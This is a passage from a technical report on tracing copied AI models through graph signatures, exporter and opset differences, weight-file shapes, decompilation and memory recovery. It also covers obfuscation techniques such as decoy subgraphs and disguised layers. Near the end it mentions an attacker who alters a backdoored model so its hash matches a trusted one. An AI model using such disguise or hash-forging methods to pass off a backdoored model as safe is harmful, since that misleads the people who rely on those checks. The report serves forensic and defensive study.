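| E | Div → Mul → Add | The next part of the model |

Block A ends immediately because two operators use its output. ReduceMean calculates the mean, and Sub subtracts it from the original numbers. Two blocks also use the result of Sub. Block D calculates the standard deviation from it, and block E divides it by the standard deviation. The ten-operator version has the same five blocks and connections, with different operators in blocks D and E.

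A signature containing the block Add, LayerNormalization cannot match the older file, which does not contain that block. A wildcard doesn't help, because `*` covers extra operators within a block but not extra branches.

A 12-layer RoBERTa has 25 layer normalizations, one after the input stage and two in each layer. Writing each with nine operators instead of one adds 200 nodes and 100 blocks to the graph. Two exports of the same RoBERTa that differ in this way would therefore be at least 200 edits apart, while two different models, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, are at most 100 apart.

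This is why Schulz and Evans's early signatures missed files with opset 16 and below, especially transformers. Schulz and Evans do not explain whether they fixed this by adding signatures or by changing the existing ones.

The fix raised true positives by fifty percent in several families, a figure that may come from how the test collection was built. The GPTNeoX family, for example, consists of one model exported with opsets 16, 17 and 18. A signature that missed the opset 16 file would match two of the three files, and matching the third would raise true positives by exactly fifty percent. If this explains the result, the fix added one file in each of these families. The result still shows that a signature can match a model in one opset and miss the same model in another.

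### Operators in newer opsets

ONNX continues to add operators of this kind. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, counted 149 additions and 217 updates to operators across the first 18 opsets. Fehlner (2026), in *ONNX v1.21.0 Released*, announced opset 26 in April 2026, and the next release added opset 27. Some of the additions replace whole sections of a language model:

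| Opset | New operators | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Attention | Relates text fragments to one another |
| 23 | RMSNormalization | Rescales numbers without subtracting their mean |
| 23 | RotaryEmbedding | Marks the position of each fragment by rotating its vector |
| 24 | Swish | Applies an activation function common in language models |
| 27 | LinearAttention | Performs a cheaper kind of attention that keeps a running summary |

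ONNX's release notes for opset 23 list new and updated operators together, but ONNX Runtime's *Integration with ONNX rel-1.18.0* identifies the three in the table as features of that release. The first update for the release to ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running ONNX models, added the new opset but not support for these operators, which gave developers a reason to keep using the older forms. A file that uses opset 23 may therefore contain an Attention node, but it doesn't have to.

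Schulz and Evans based one of their ModernBERT signatures on the model's attention mechanism. Attention written in simple operators needs at least two matrix multiplications, a scaling step and a Softmax, which turns scores into proportions. If a newer export replaces these with a single Attention node, the signature will probably fail. A new signature based on that node would be less specific, because the operator described in ONNX's *Attention* covers several variants of attention and many different models could use it.

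Single operators can also hide differences in design. ONNX's *LinearAttention* describes an operator with an attribute that selects one of four update rules. The model keeps a matrix $S$ as its running summary. For each text fragment it computes a key vector $k$, a value vector $v$ and, under some rules, a rate $\beta$. The "linear" and "delta" rules are

$$S_{\text{new}} = S + k v^\top, \qquad S_{\text{new}} = S + \beta k\,(v - S^\top k)^\top.$$

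The linear rule adds the new value to the summary. The delta rule adds only the difference between the new value and the value the summary already gives for that key. The other two rules, gated and gated delta, shrink the old summary before adding to it.

In a graph without attributes, all four rules have the same operator name. The delta rule needs an extra input for the rate and the gated rule needs one for the amount of shrinking, so both can be distinguished from the linear rule. But these two rules are hard to tell apart from each other, except by the operators that calculate the extra input.

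### PyTorch's older and newer exporters

The software that writes an ONNX file also affects its graph. PyTorch has two ONNX exporters. The older one uses TorchScript, an earlier system for recording PyTorch models. The newer one appeared in version 2.1 and became the default in version 2.9, according to PyTorch's release notes. The same export command can therefore produce a different graph after somebody updates PyTorch.

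The newer exporter records the model as an exported program, which uses a standardised set of PyTorch operators and contains almost no ordinary Python code. It then translates this program into ONNX and, since PyTorch 2.7, optimises the result by default. Users can choose the opset (the version of ONNX's operator set) and supply their own translations for individual operators. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, exporting a rotary embedding with opset 23 gives a graph with a single node.

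The public results for ShadowGenes probably provide little information about files from PyTorch's newer exporter. The ONNX Model Zoo's newer files date from around 2023, long before PyTorch changed its default exporter, so most of the PyTorch models almost certainly came from the older one.

Input sizes can also affect the graph. By default, the exporter treats the sizes of the example inputs as fixed, and the user has to specify which ones may vary. If a size is fixed, export software can precompute anything that depends only on that size and store the result as a constant. Most of the published DeBERTa signature appears to describe steps that expand an array to a size calculated while the model runs, so the signature could miss a DeBERTa model exported with fixed input sizes.

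### Matching a model across versions

The simplest solution is to write a separate signature for each form of a model. This keeps every signature specific and easy to check, but the number of signatures can grow quickly. For example, a modern language model that uses RMS normalization, rotary embeddings, attention and Swish has up to 16 forms if an exporter can write each of these as one node or several. Most signatures cover only part of a model, so they need fewer versions, but analysts still have to check them whenever ONNX or an exporter changes.

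Developers of conversion and optimisation software have the same maintenance problem. ONNX Runtime fuses operators to speed up models, and its fusion rules check which version of each operator a file uses. *Sync optimizer opset versions with CPU kernel registrations*, a change to ONNX Runtime, extended these checks to newer versions of common operators such as Conv, Transpose and Reshape. Without such a change, a rule can skip a newer file that still contains the pattern the rule is meant to fuse.

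Wildcards need less upkeep. They work well for small changes within a block, such as batch normalization between a convolution and a ReLU, but they also make a signature match more unrelated models. They cannot cover the older form of layer normalization, because it has branches.

The most general solution is to rewrite every graph into a canonical form before comparing it. A program could do this in five steps:

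1. Translate operator names into one vocabulary, so that Conv2D becomes Conv and an activation node with the attribute ReLU becomes Relu.
2. Fold batch normalization into the preceding convolution wherever possible.
3. Calculate everything that depends only on constants.
4. Replace complex operators with simpler ones.
5. Replace equivalent simple operators with one standard choice.

ONNX makes the fourth step easier because it defines many complex operators, including LayerNormalization, Attention and LinearAttention, as functions. Its guide for contributors describes functions as a way to express complex operators through more primitive ones. ONNX's Python tools also include an inliner, which replaces functions with their contents, and a version converter, which rewrites a model for another opset.

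Layer normalization shows why the fifth step is necessary. The older PyTorch exporter wrote it as nine operators, but expanding the single operator as ONNX specifies gives ten. To make the two versions match, the program also has to replace Pow with a multiplication when the exponent is 2, and division with Reciprocal followed by Mul. Both versions then have the same ten operators and connections. The expanded version may also contain Cast nodes, which change the precision of numbers, so the program needs another rule to remove or ignore them.

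A program could instead merge simple operators into complex ones. This gives shorter graphs that are easier to read, but the program has to recognise every common way of writing a calculation. If it misses one, two copies of the same model will still look different.

Either way, the program needs the graph's constants and attributes, which ShadowGenes discards. A constant shows that Pow squares a number, and an attribute shows which activation function a node applies. The program must therefore rewrite the graph before removing them, and a faulty rewrite rule could make two different models look the same.

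Rewriting graphs into a canonical form can also erase useful evidence. Treating every formula for GELU as the same operator would be right for deciding whether two graphs perform almost the same calculation, but it could remove the Tanh that identifies BigBird. An investigator would do better to keep the original graph as well, since small choices such as the GELU formula can show which code or export software produced a file.

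No set of rules covers every way of writing the same function. A canonical form mainly helps with ordinary conversions, where the software makes predictable changes. Someone who rewrites a graph deliberately can look for changes that the rules miss.

### When conversion changes the model's behaviour

Converters are supposed to preserve what a model computes, but they sometimes fail. Jajal and colleagues analysed 200 closed bug reports, half about the PyTorch-to-ONNX converter and half about the TensorFlow-to-ONNX converter. In 112 cases (56%) the converter crashed. In 65 cases (33%) it produced a model that looked valid but computed something different.

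Of the 200 failures, 148 occurred when the converter replaced the original operators with ONNX ones. This is difficult because the two sets of operators do not correspond exactly. For example, PyTorch has one operation that finds the largest number in each row and its position, while ONNX needs a ReduceMax node for the number and an ArgMax node for the position. Another 19 failures occurred during optimisation, including a case of incorrect folding in the TensorFlow converter.

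Bug reports don't show how often conversion goes wrong, since people rarely report successes. So Jajal and colleagues also converted 1,761 Hugging Face models that had both PyTorch and TensorFlow versions, and 3,544 randomly generated models. They ran each original and its converted copy on the same inputs and counted a mismatch if any output differed by at least $10^{-7}$.

| Models | Conversions attempted | Copies that ran | Copies with different outputs | Share of copies that ran |
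|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Hugging Face | 3,522 | 2,593 | 20 | 0.8% |
| Generated at random | 3,544 | 1,244 | 320 | 26% |

Jajal and colleagues report a rate of 9% for the generated models, but they divide by all 3,544, including those that never ran. The 26% is a better estimate of how often a conversion that seems successful is wrong. It is still not a good estimate for ordinary models, because the generated ones contain unusual combinations of operators that converter developers are unlikely to have tested.

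The limit of $10^{-7}$ is also very strict. It is about the size of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1, so some mismatches may be harmless rounding. But the tests may have missed some errors in the Hugging Face models, because the researchers ran those models only on the sample inputs that came with them, while each generated model received 100 random inputs.

The models that failed and those that worked used almost the same operators, so individual operators did not explain the mismatches. But 312 of the 320 generated models with different outputs contained a sequence of operators that never occurred in a correctly converted model. Errors may therefore depend on how a converter handles several operators together, although the researchers did not test the sequences separately.

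Even models with identical architectures did not always convert equally well. In the TensorFlow test, 183 conversions of T5, a language model from Google, succeeded and 122 failed at some stage. Jajal and colleagues could not find the cause. They also cite an earlier study by Louloudakis and colleagues, which found failures in 10 of 36 conversions between programming libraries.

A faulty conversion can make a copied model produce different outputs from the original, so different outputs do not rule out copying. ONNX files can record the name and version of the software that wrote them. If that record is accurate, an investigator can convert the original with the same software and check whether the result has the same graph and the same errors as the suspect file.

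## Files that contain no readable graph

Most large language models come as files of weights without a computational graph. The architecture is in a short configuration file and in program code that builds the network. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, tells users to download the model's weights from Hugging Face and its code from GitHub, then run a script that rearranges the weights to suit the code. ShadowGenes cannot search such a release until somebody builds a graph from it.

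Three common file formats store a network's tensors (arrays of numbers) but don't record which operations use them, or in what order. A PyTorch state dictionary pairs each tensor with a name. Safetensors stores a list of names, shapes and number types, followed by the numbers. GGUF, which many people use to run language models on their own computers, also stores settings such as the architecture's name and the number of layers.

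### What names and shapes reveal

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In most of its layers, a router sends each text fragment to a few of many small networks, called experts. R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, has the same architecture because DeepSeek made it by training V3 further. The configuration file of an R1 copy on Hugging Face, together with the model code, gives these shapes for the main tensors in one layer:

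| Tensor | Shape | Role |
|---|---|---|
| q_a_proj | 1,536 × 7,168 | Compresses the input for the attention queries |
| q_b_proj | 24,576 × 1,536 | Expands the result into queries |
| kv_a_proj_with_mqa | 576 × 7,168 | Compresses the input for the keys and values |
| kv_b_proj | 32,768 × 512 | Expands the result into keys and values |
| o_proj | 7,168 × 16,384 | Combines the results of attention |
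| gate | 256 × 7,168 | Scores the experts |
| gate_proj and up_proj (in each expert) | 2,048 × 7,168 | Begin the expert's calculation |
| down_proj (in each expert) | 7,168 × 2,048 | Finishes it |

Few other designs compress 7,168 numbers to 576 before attention, so a file whose shapes all match this list very likely has DeepSeek-V3's design.

An investigator can also use shapes to check a declared setting. Each expert has $3 \times 2{,}048 \times 7{,}168$ weights, or about 44 million. The configuration declares 256 experts per layer in 58 of the 61 layers, for a total of 654 billion expert weights. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), which describes a way to combine DeepSeek's models, gives 671 billion for the whole network. The declared number of experts therefore fits the model's size.

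Operations without weights add no tensors to the file. The list above would be the same if the router used a softmax instead of a sigmoid, or if each token went to four experts instead of eight. The rotary embedding, which encodes positions, is also missing from the list. Hugging Face's *modeling deepseek*, a modified copy of DeepSeek's model code, calculates the rotation frequencies when it builds the network and marks them as not to be saved.

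Someone can rename every tensor with a short script and make the same changes in the code without affecting the model's outputs. Sorting the tensors by shape avoids relying on names, but ordinary software also joins and splits tensors, which changes their shapes. For example, code on GitCode for a model of this kind keeps the gate_proj and up_proj weights of all the experts in a layer in one large tensor. An investigator would have to split that tensor before comparing it with DeepSeek's files.

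A declared model type also doesn't show where a model's weights came from. The R1 configuration gives its model type as "deepseek_v3", which determines which code the software runs. An independent team that trained DeepSeek's design from scratch could truthfully use the same label. Hugging Face's *configuration deepseek*, from a repository of the Chinese company JD, also describes its settings under DeepSeek's name, wherever the weights loaded with it came from.

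A copier can easily remove a label, and Cisco's configuration check depends on such labels. Hugging Face's *modeling timaai* starts with nearly the same imports as DeepSeek's code but introduces a "timaai" model. It could be a renamed copy of DeepSeek's code or of the Llama code that DeepSeek's programmers drew on.

### Rebuilding a graph by running the code

To get a graph from a weights file, an investigator uses the configuration and the code to build an empty network, loads the weights into it by name, and traces it on a sample input, as Jiang and colleagues did in DARA. The resulting graph describes the code as well as the file, because the weights don't determine how the program carries out a calculation.

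Hugging Face's *Experts backends* documents several interchangeable ways to run a model's experts. One loops over the selected experts and runs each on its own fragments. Another copies the selected experts' weights for every fragment and does all the multiplications as one batch. A third sorts the fragments by expert and uses a single grouped multiplication. The first should produce a graph with a separate set of operators for each expert, while the other two should produce only a few operators for all of them. A signature based on repeated experts would then match or miss the same model depending on a software setting.

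Loading the weights partly checks the code, because the software normally reports an error if tensors are missing or have the wrong shape. The weights would still load into code with the wrong activation function, but the model would probably produce poor text, so an investigator should also test whether the rebuilt model works. Neither check can distinguish between two correct programs that implement the same calculation differently.

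### HiddenLayer's graph of DeepSeek

In 2025, HiddenLayer converted DeepSeek's R1 to ONNX and compared its graph with those of V3, DeepSeekMoE (an earlier DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model) and Meta's Llama 3.1. The company wanted signatures that would detect unapproved deployments of R1 inside an organisation. A signature its analysts had already written for Llama also matched R1. They then found patterns specific to DeepSeek in the rotary embedding, in what they took to be masking, and in the experts.

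In DeepSeek's graph, the rotary embedding appeared in every layer, while in Llama 3.1 it appeared once at the start. An Einsum operator led to separate sine and cosine branches, each with a Mul operator that DeepSeekMoE lacked. HiddenLayer traced the Mul operators to YaRN, a technique for extending a model to longer texts, and used the whole pattern for a targeted signature.

Much of this pattern depends on how programmers arranged the code. Each attention layer in DeepSeek's program has its own rotary component, so the graph repeats the calculation. The Einsum probably comes from the line that multiplies every position by every frequency, which other programs write as an ordinary matrix multiplication. HiddenLayer also found part of the pattern in an export of Code Llama, a model with Llama's design, but not in Llama 3.1. This suggests the pattern varies more with the version of the code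 than with the model family.

The pattern could easily disappear. The modified copy on Hugging Face has a rotary component that does not use YaRN, so a graph made from it should lack the Mul operators that distinguished V3 from DeepSeekMoE.

The code also stores its sines and cosines after the first run and recalculates them only for a longer text. If somebody runs the model once and then records it on a text of the same length, the graph should contain stored tables instead of the Einsum, Sin and Cos operators. The weights would be identical in all these cases.

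The masking pattern has a similar problem. A causal mask stops a fragment from using information from later fragments. In each layer, HiddenLayer found sixteen copies of what looked like a masking pattern, arranged in groups of four, and considered the grouping unique to V3's architecture.

The code suggests a different explanation. DeepSeek's attention splits each query and key into a part with position information and a part without. To rejoin the parts, the program creates an empty array for the queries and another for the keys, then copies two parts into each, which takes four copying steps per layer. The arrays have four dimensions, and PyTorch's older ONNX exporter prepares a separate index for each dimension when it writes a step like this. Four steps with four indices each would give sixteen similar patterns in groups of four, as HiddenLayer counted.

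This is an inference from the code, but it would also explain why DeepSeekMoE, which has ordinary attention, lacked the pattern. Llama 3.1 had single copies of the pattern. That fits either explanation, because code that prepares a causal mask may also write into part of an array. If the inference is right, a programmer could remove the marker from V3 without changing the model's outputs by joining the two parts with a Concat operator.

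### Fifty-five experts or 256

The experts appeared from the fourth layer on, which matches DeepSeek's configuration, where the first three layers are ordinary. But HiddenLayer counted 55 experts per layer in V3 and 67 in R1, and concluded that R1 has more experts. The published configurations specify 256 per layer for both models. R1's configuration is in the copy on Hugging Face, and EasyDeL, a separate software library, uses 256 as its default for V3. With 55 experts per layer, the experts would contain about 141 billion weights instead of 654 billion.

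The likely reason is that tracing recorded only the experts that the sample text reached. The code on Hugging Face counts the fragments that the router has sent to each expert and skips any expert that received none. A skipped expert performs no operations, so it leaves no nodes in the graph. Each fragment goes to eight experts, so a sample needs at least seven fragments to reach 55 experts and nine to reach 67.

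If the router chose all experts equally often, a text of $n$ fragments would reach an average of

$$256\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{8}{256}\right)^n\right)$$

experts in a layer. Eight fragments would reach about 57 and ten would reach about 70. HiddenLayer's counts are therefore what one would expect from a short sentence. Real routers have preferences, so the sample could have been somewhat longer.

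Other software is consistent with this explanation. The program on GitCode also loops only over experts that have received a fragment. vLLM's *deepseek v3* documents a version of the expert layer that sends every fragment to every expert while software analyses the model for compression. This would serve little purpose if ordinary samples reached all the experts.

HiddenLayer gives one number of experts per model, which fits this explanation less well because each layer has its own router and the number of experts reached should vary between layers. The analysts may have counted a single layer or reported a typical value. They do not describe their sample input or export settings, and no source confirms the explanation. Repeating the export with a longer text would test it, because the number of experts in the graph should rise if the explanation is right.

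An export like this would also be unreliable as a working model. The program converts each expert's fragment count into an ordinary Python number, which tracing treats as fixed, so the ONNX file could give wrong results for any text that the router handles differently from the sample.

Each expert needs six main operators (three MatMul, two Mul and one Sigmoid), so twelve extra experts in each of 58 layers would add 4,176 nodes, even though V3 and R1 have the same architecture. Their edit distance would be over forty times that between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. A signature with a low `min_repeats` would still match both, so HiddenLayer's expert pattern could be useful even if its count is wrong.

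These signatures would need updating for DeepSeek's next design. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the new models replace the router's Sigmoid activation function with the square root of a Softplus and use experts starting in the first layer. Both changes remove traits that HiddenLayer noted in V3.

### Compiled programs

Some developers compile a model into an executable program to make it run faster or to hide its design. The compiler replaces operators with machine instructions. A matrix multiplication, for example, becomes a pair of nested loops that compute

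$$y_j = \sum_i W_{ji}\,x_i,$$

with the outer loop running once for each output and the inner loop once for each input. The program no longer contains an operator named MatMul, but its loops still perform one.

A decompiler can recover the graph from these instructions. It locates the code for each operator, derives a formula for its output, and looks for a known operator with the same formula. It gets the sizes from the number of times each loop runs, and finds the connections by tracking which functions read memory that others have written. An investigator can then compare the recovered graph with a signature, allowing for any operators that the compiler fused.

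Two well-known decompilers are DnD (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) and BTD (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) describes DnD as analysing the loops of each operator and BTD as recognising operators with a learned model. Both also derive formulas from the instructions. They recover weights and common layer types but fail on custom layers, because these match no known operator. Neither works on an encrypted program, since both analyse the file without running it.

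### Recovering a model from memory

A program has to decrypt a model before using it, so Oygenblik and colleagues built ZEN, a tool that analyses a snapshot of a computer's memory taken while the model is running. ZEN recovers the graph and the weights, as earlier tools did, and also the compiled Python functions that implement the model. In one example, it found 59,054 functions in the memory of a drone's vision system and narrowed them to 342 that belonged to the model.

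ZEN compares the recovered model with a library of known base models. It keeps the candidates that share at least one identical function and scores each on structure and code. The structural score combines a comparison of the graphs with differences in layer types, shapes and numbers of weights. The code score is based on pairs of similar functions. Judging from ZEN's published examples, structure makes up about a quarter of the final score.

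The researchers tested ZEN on seven base models and 14 customised versions, and it chose the right base for all 21. The seven base models were already in the library, so the 14 customised versions are the real test. These results for five of them show how much the code contributed:

| Customised model | Structure, correct base | Structure, best wrong base | Code, correct base | Code, best wrong base |
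|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-HIC | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| YOLOv8-SPD | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-SE | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| nanoGPT with LoRA | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.03 |

The structural score alone would have chosen the right base in 11 of the 14 cases, tied in one and been wrong in two. In one of the errors, it would have traced nanoGPT with LoRA, a small language model with added matrices, to ResNet. The code score alone would have been right every time, but a copier who rewrites a model in another programming library would remove much of that evidence.

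ZEN's scores also don't depend on the values of the weights. Oygenblik and colleagues count Llama 3 as a customised Llama 2, and its structure is nearly identical, but Meta trained the two models separately, so they are independent by Cisco's definition. The test therefore measures how well ZEN identifies reused designs and code. An investigator who wants evidence of weight lineage can still use the weights ZEN recovers in a separate comparison.

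The method requires access to the running machine and a complete memory snapshot. The current version handles only Python systems built with common packages, and hardware that encrypts memory would block it. The test left out models whose base was missing from the library, so it provides no false positive rate for them.

### Models inside phone apps

Many phone apps store their models as separate files. An investigator can extract an unencrypted TensorFlow Lite file from an app and read its graph directly. *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) searched 20,000 popular Android apps from Google Play and found at least one TensorFlow Lite model in 149 of them, or 0.7%. Apps have changed a lot since then, and the search missed models in other formats.

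The researchers wanted to know which of these models developers had built from MobileNetV2, which app developers often download already trained. They compared behaviour instead of graphs, using pairs of an ordinary image $x_i$ and an altered version $x'_i$ that they had designed to change the original model's answer. For a model $f$, they recorded the list

$$\big(\text{dist}(f(x_1), f(x'_1)),\ \dots,\ \text{dist}(f(x_n), f(x'_n))\big),$$

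where dist measures how far apart two outputs are. They then computed the cosine similarity between the lists from two models. This works even when the models have different tasks, because it never compares their outputs directly.

On 144 pairs of models with known reuse, the method scored the related model higher than unrelated ones in 91.7% of cases. From the apps, Li and colleagues could test 35 models that accepted the same image size as MobileNetV2. Those with "MobileNet" in their file names tended to cluster near the original.

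This shows the method runs on real apps, but it does not measure how many developers reused the trained weights. Nobody knew the origin of the 35 models, and a developer who trained MobileNetV2 from scratch would probably also put "MobileNet" in the file name. A better study would obtain training records from some of the developers or compare the extracted weights with the published ones.

### Which files can support which claims

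The table applies when the investigator has the suspected original in the same form but no other code, configuration or documents. Whatever the file type, a claim of unauthorised copying needs outside evidence.

| What the investigator has | Same family | Same architecture | Shared weight lineage | Unauthorised copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONNX or TensorFlow Lite file with weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, by comparing weights | No |
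| ONNX file without weights | Yes | Only if the file records the sizes | No | No |
| Safetensors file or PyTorch state dictionary | Usually, from names and shapes | Sizes only | Yes, by comparing weights | No |
| GGUF file | Usually, from shapes and declared settings | Sizes and declared settings only | Yes, allowing for rounding | No |
| Configuration file alone | Only as declared | Only as declared | No | No |
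| Compiled program | After decompilation | Partly, if the decompiler recognises every layer | If the decompiler recovers the weights | No |
| Encrypted model file | No | No | No | No |
| Memory snapshot of a running model | After recovery | After recovery, except for unknown custom layers | Yes, by comparing the recovered weights | No |

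## Whether a copier can disguise the graph

A copier who expects an investigation can change a model's graph to disguise it. *Origin Tracer* (2025) defines obfuscation as a change to a model's weights or architecture that conceals its original structure but preserves its function. Most published work on such changes comes from developers who want to protect their own models from theft, but a copier could make similar changes to a stolen model.

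### Many graphs for one function

Arithmetic allows the same calculation in many forms, so many different graphs can compute one function. The possible changes fall into three broad classes:

- **Adding neutral operations.** Adding zero or multiplying by one creates a new node but leaves the result unchanged.
- **Splitting or merging operators.** If $W = BA$, then $Wx = B(Ax)$, so two matrix multiplications can replace one, or one can replace two.
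- **Reordering.** Max pooling keeps the largest number in each small region of an image. It gives the same result before or after a ReLU, because a ReLU never makes a smaller number overtake a larger one.

Anyone can add one more neutral operation to a graph, so the number of equivalent graphs has no limit.

Ordinary software makes many of these changes to speed models up. *Proteus* (Gao, Haghifam and colleagues, 2024) describes compilers that apply hand-written rules of this kind, and one, TASO, that generates its own rules and checks that they are correct. An unusual graph may therefore come from an optimiser rather than from someone trying to disguise a copy.

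### Hiding a design from an outside firm

Gao and colleagues built Proteus for companies that want an outside firm to speed up a model without learning its design. To cut the graph into $n$ parts, Proteus first picks a random edge, merges the two nodes it connects, and repeats until $n$ groups remain. It runs this procedure several times and keeps the division with the most even sizes.

Proteus then makes $k$ decoys for each part. A neural network generates their shapes, and Proteus selects those whose statistics, such as size and average number of connections, are close to the real part's. A solver fills in operators that can legally follow one another, and Proteus keeps the most realistic sequences. The firm optimises all the parts, real and fake. The owner then discards the decoys and joins the real parts.

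Someone who wants the design must pick the real part from each set of $k+1$, which gives $(k+1)^n$ combinations. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to recognise decoys. If the classifier rejects a share $\beta$ of the decoys without rejecting any real part, the number of combinations left is about

$$\big(1 + (1-\beta)k\big)^n.$$

They used 20 decoys for each part. These are three of their nine results, with a comparison in which the decoys had random operators:

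| Model | Parts | Combinations at first | Decoys rejected | Combinations left | Left with random operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16 | $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ | 91.0% | $1.4 \times 10^{7}$ | 3 |
| ResNet | 10 | $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ | 45.1% | $6.1 \times 10^{10}$ | 1 |
| Inception | 19 | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 22.9% | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | about 7,700 |

People did no better than the classifier. Thirteen machine learning researchers judged whether each of 20 graphs was real, and their average accuracy was 52%, about the same as guessing.

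The loss in speed was small. Models optimised in parts with ONNX Runtime ran 8% slower on average than models optimised whole, and 12% slower at worst. With another compiler, Hidet, they ran about 2% slower on average. The firm also has to process 21 parts for every real one.

These numbers measure how hard it is to recover an exact design. Recognising the network's family could be much easier. Gao and colleagues used parts of 8 to 16 nodes, and the residual unit of a ResNet-50 has only seven, so a whole unit can fit inside one part. Proteus can add decoys based on popular networks to guard against this, but Gao and colleagues did not test whether someone could still name the family.

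Proteus also hides the graph only while the outside firm has it. The finished model contains no decoys, so its graph is not disguised. A copier who releases a working model needs a disguise that stays in place while the model runs.

### Disguises for models on phones

*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that disguises TensorFlow Lite models before developers put them in apps. It gives every layer a random name, moves the weights out of the model file and into the software that runs it, and records false sizes. It also adds extra connections and layers to the file, and the modified software ignores them. On 1,000 random inputs, all ten disguised models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals.

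Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of the added connections and layers with a graph kernel, which scores the similarity of two graphs from 0 to 1:

| Added to each model | Average similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| 10 connections and 10 layers | 0.86 |
| 20 connections and 20 layers | 0.74 |
| 30 connections and 30 layers | 0.67 |

The reported normal range between different models is 0.50 to 0.95, so a disguised copy can look no closer to its original than an unrelated model does. For example, MNASNet scored 0.76 against its most heavily disguised version and 0.99 against an ordinary EfficientNet. This kernel was therefore a poor guide to identity even without any disguise. Large models were harder to disguise, and MiDaS, which estimates depth in images, still scored 0.92 with the most additions.

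The disguise added about 1% to the running time and 20% to the memory use. It is fast because the extra layers do almost no work, but this also means that the false structure is only in the file, and someone who records what the program computes can ignore it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, reports that ModelObfuscator is vulnerable to this kind of observation. A successor called DynaMO alters the weights of operators in pairs, so that the correct values appear only when both operators have run.

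Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, extend this idea. Their method, KeyObf, multiplies the output of one layer by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and reverses the change at a later point. The reversal needs secret numbers that the owner gives only to authorised users. For an activation function $\text{ReLU}_\beta$ that limits its output to between 0 and $\beta$, they prove that

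$$\text{ReLU}_\beta\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\text{ReLU}_\beta(\alpha z)\right) = \text{ReLU}_\beta(z).$$

For example, let $\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 6$ and $z = 10$. The inner function gives 2.5, dividing by 0.25 gives 10, and the outer function reduces this to 6, the same as the original result.

Accuracy on six image models stayed almost the same, but the average inference time rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds. The correction steps affect the output, so they also appear when someone records the running model. The two studies used different models and hardware, but their results suggest that a disguise adds more overhead when it has to withstand observation. An extraction tool still recovered 48.9% of the weights.

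Some developers may have good reasons to release one model with many different graphs. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose giving every user a different version, so that an attack designed on one device is less likely to work on another. Their tool adds, splits and merges layers and slightly changes the weights. It reduced the success of such attacks by 49% on average. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of such defences, describes another tool, CustomDLCoder, which turns the model into program code.

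### The cost of a more tolerant signature

An analyst can make a signature tolerate extra nodes by adding wildcards, but the signature then matches more unrelated models. Suppose the signature describes the main branch of a small ResNet as Conv, Relu, Conv. One neutral node added to that branch would prevent a match, and changing the signature to Conv, `*`, Conv would restore it.

The new version also matches the main branch of MobileNetV2, which in ONNX normally runs Conv → Clip → Conv → Clip → Conv, where Clip limits numbers to a fixed range. The analyst can exclude that branch by writing Conv, `*`, Relu, `*`, Conv, but this pattern still matches any unbranched run that starts and ends with a convolution and has a Relu in between. The rest of the signature must then distinguish ResNet from every other network with such a run, and each further wildcard makes that harder.

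Neither of Schulz and Evans's wildcards can express "at most one extra node", so an analyst who wants that limit has to write a separate signature for each case. Either way, the analyst needs to test the signatures on unrelated models as well as on altered copies, because testing on altered copies alone would always make the loosest signature look best.

### When the original structure is gone

Rewriting a graph does not change the function it computes, so an investigator who has the suspected original can run both models on the same inputs. If the outputs match on many varied inputs, apart from rounding differences, independent training is a very unlikely explanation. The more closely a disguise preserves the outputs, the stronger this evidence is. A copier can weaken the evidence by also fine-tuning the model.

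Removing layers or distilling a model into a smaller one changes its architecture. No rewriting rule can restore the original graph, because the new graph has no record of the missing layers. A pruned copy still contains some of the original weights, while a distilled copy may contain none. Song and colleagues describe an earlier method, DeepObfuscation, that disguises a complex network by distilling it into a shallow one.

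In these cases, the investigator needs tests of weights or behaviour that work across architectures. *Ghost in the Transformer* proposes a test of weights for cases where developers falsely claim to have trained a model themselves.

A test for copied networks can be more likely to miss a copy if it also compares graph structure. Liu and colleagues trained the structural part of their hash to treat two graphs as different if one had a new layer, or more than 5% extra nodes within a layer. This could make the hash of a copy with added layers less similar to the original's. They tested only altered copies whose weights had changed, so they did not measure this effect.

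### Making an innocent model look copied

Research on ownership claims has mostly assumed that the accuser is honest. In many schemes, the accuser presents inputs for which the original and suspect models give the same unusual output. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, found that a dishonest accuser can instead choose inputs that cause errors across many independent models. Their false claims always succeeded against the type of scheme they studied and also worked on Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

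*FIT-Print* (2025) reports a similar result for three other methods. After the attack, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer. Any threshold that flagged the copies would therefore also flag innocent developers' models. The paper proposes a "targeted" fingerprint as a remedy.

These attacks work on behavioural fingerprints. An accuser can make a false claim based on structure without any attack if the signature describes a published design. An accuser could also study the suspect's graph first and then write a signature that fits both models. Choosing the signature before anyone examines the suspect would prevent this, and testing it on independent models would show how often it matches models that weren't copied.

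Someone could also forge a match to make a dangerous model look safe. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who modifies a backdoored model until its hash matches a trusted model's. Matching the trusted model's structure is even easier if its design is published.

### What an investigator can still find

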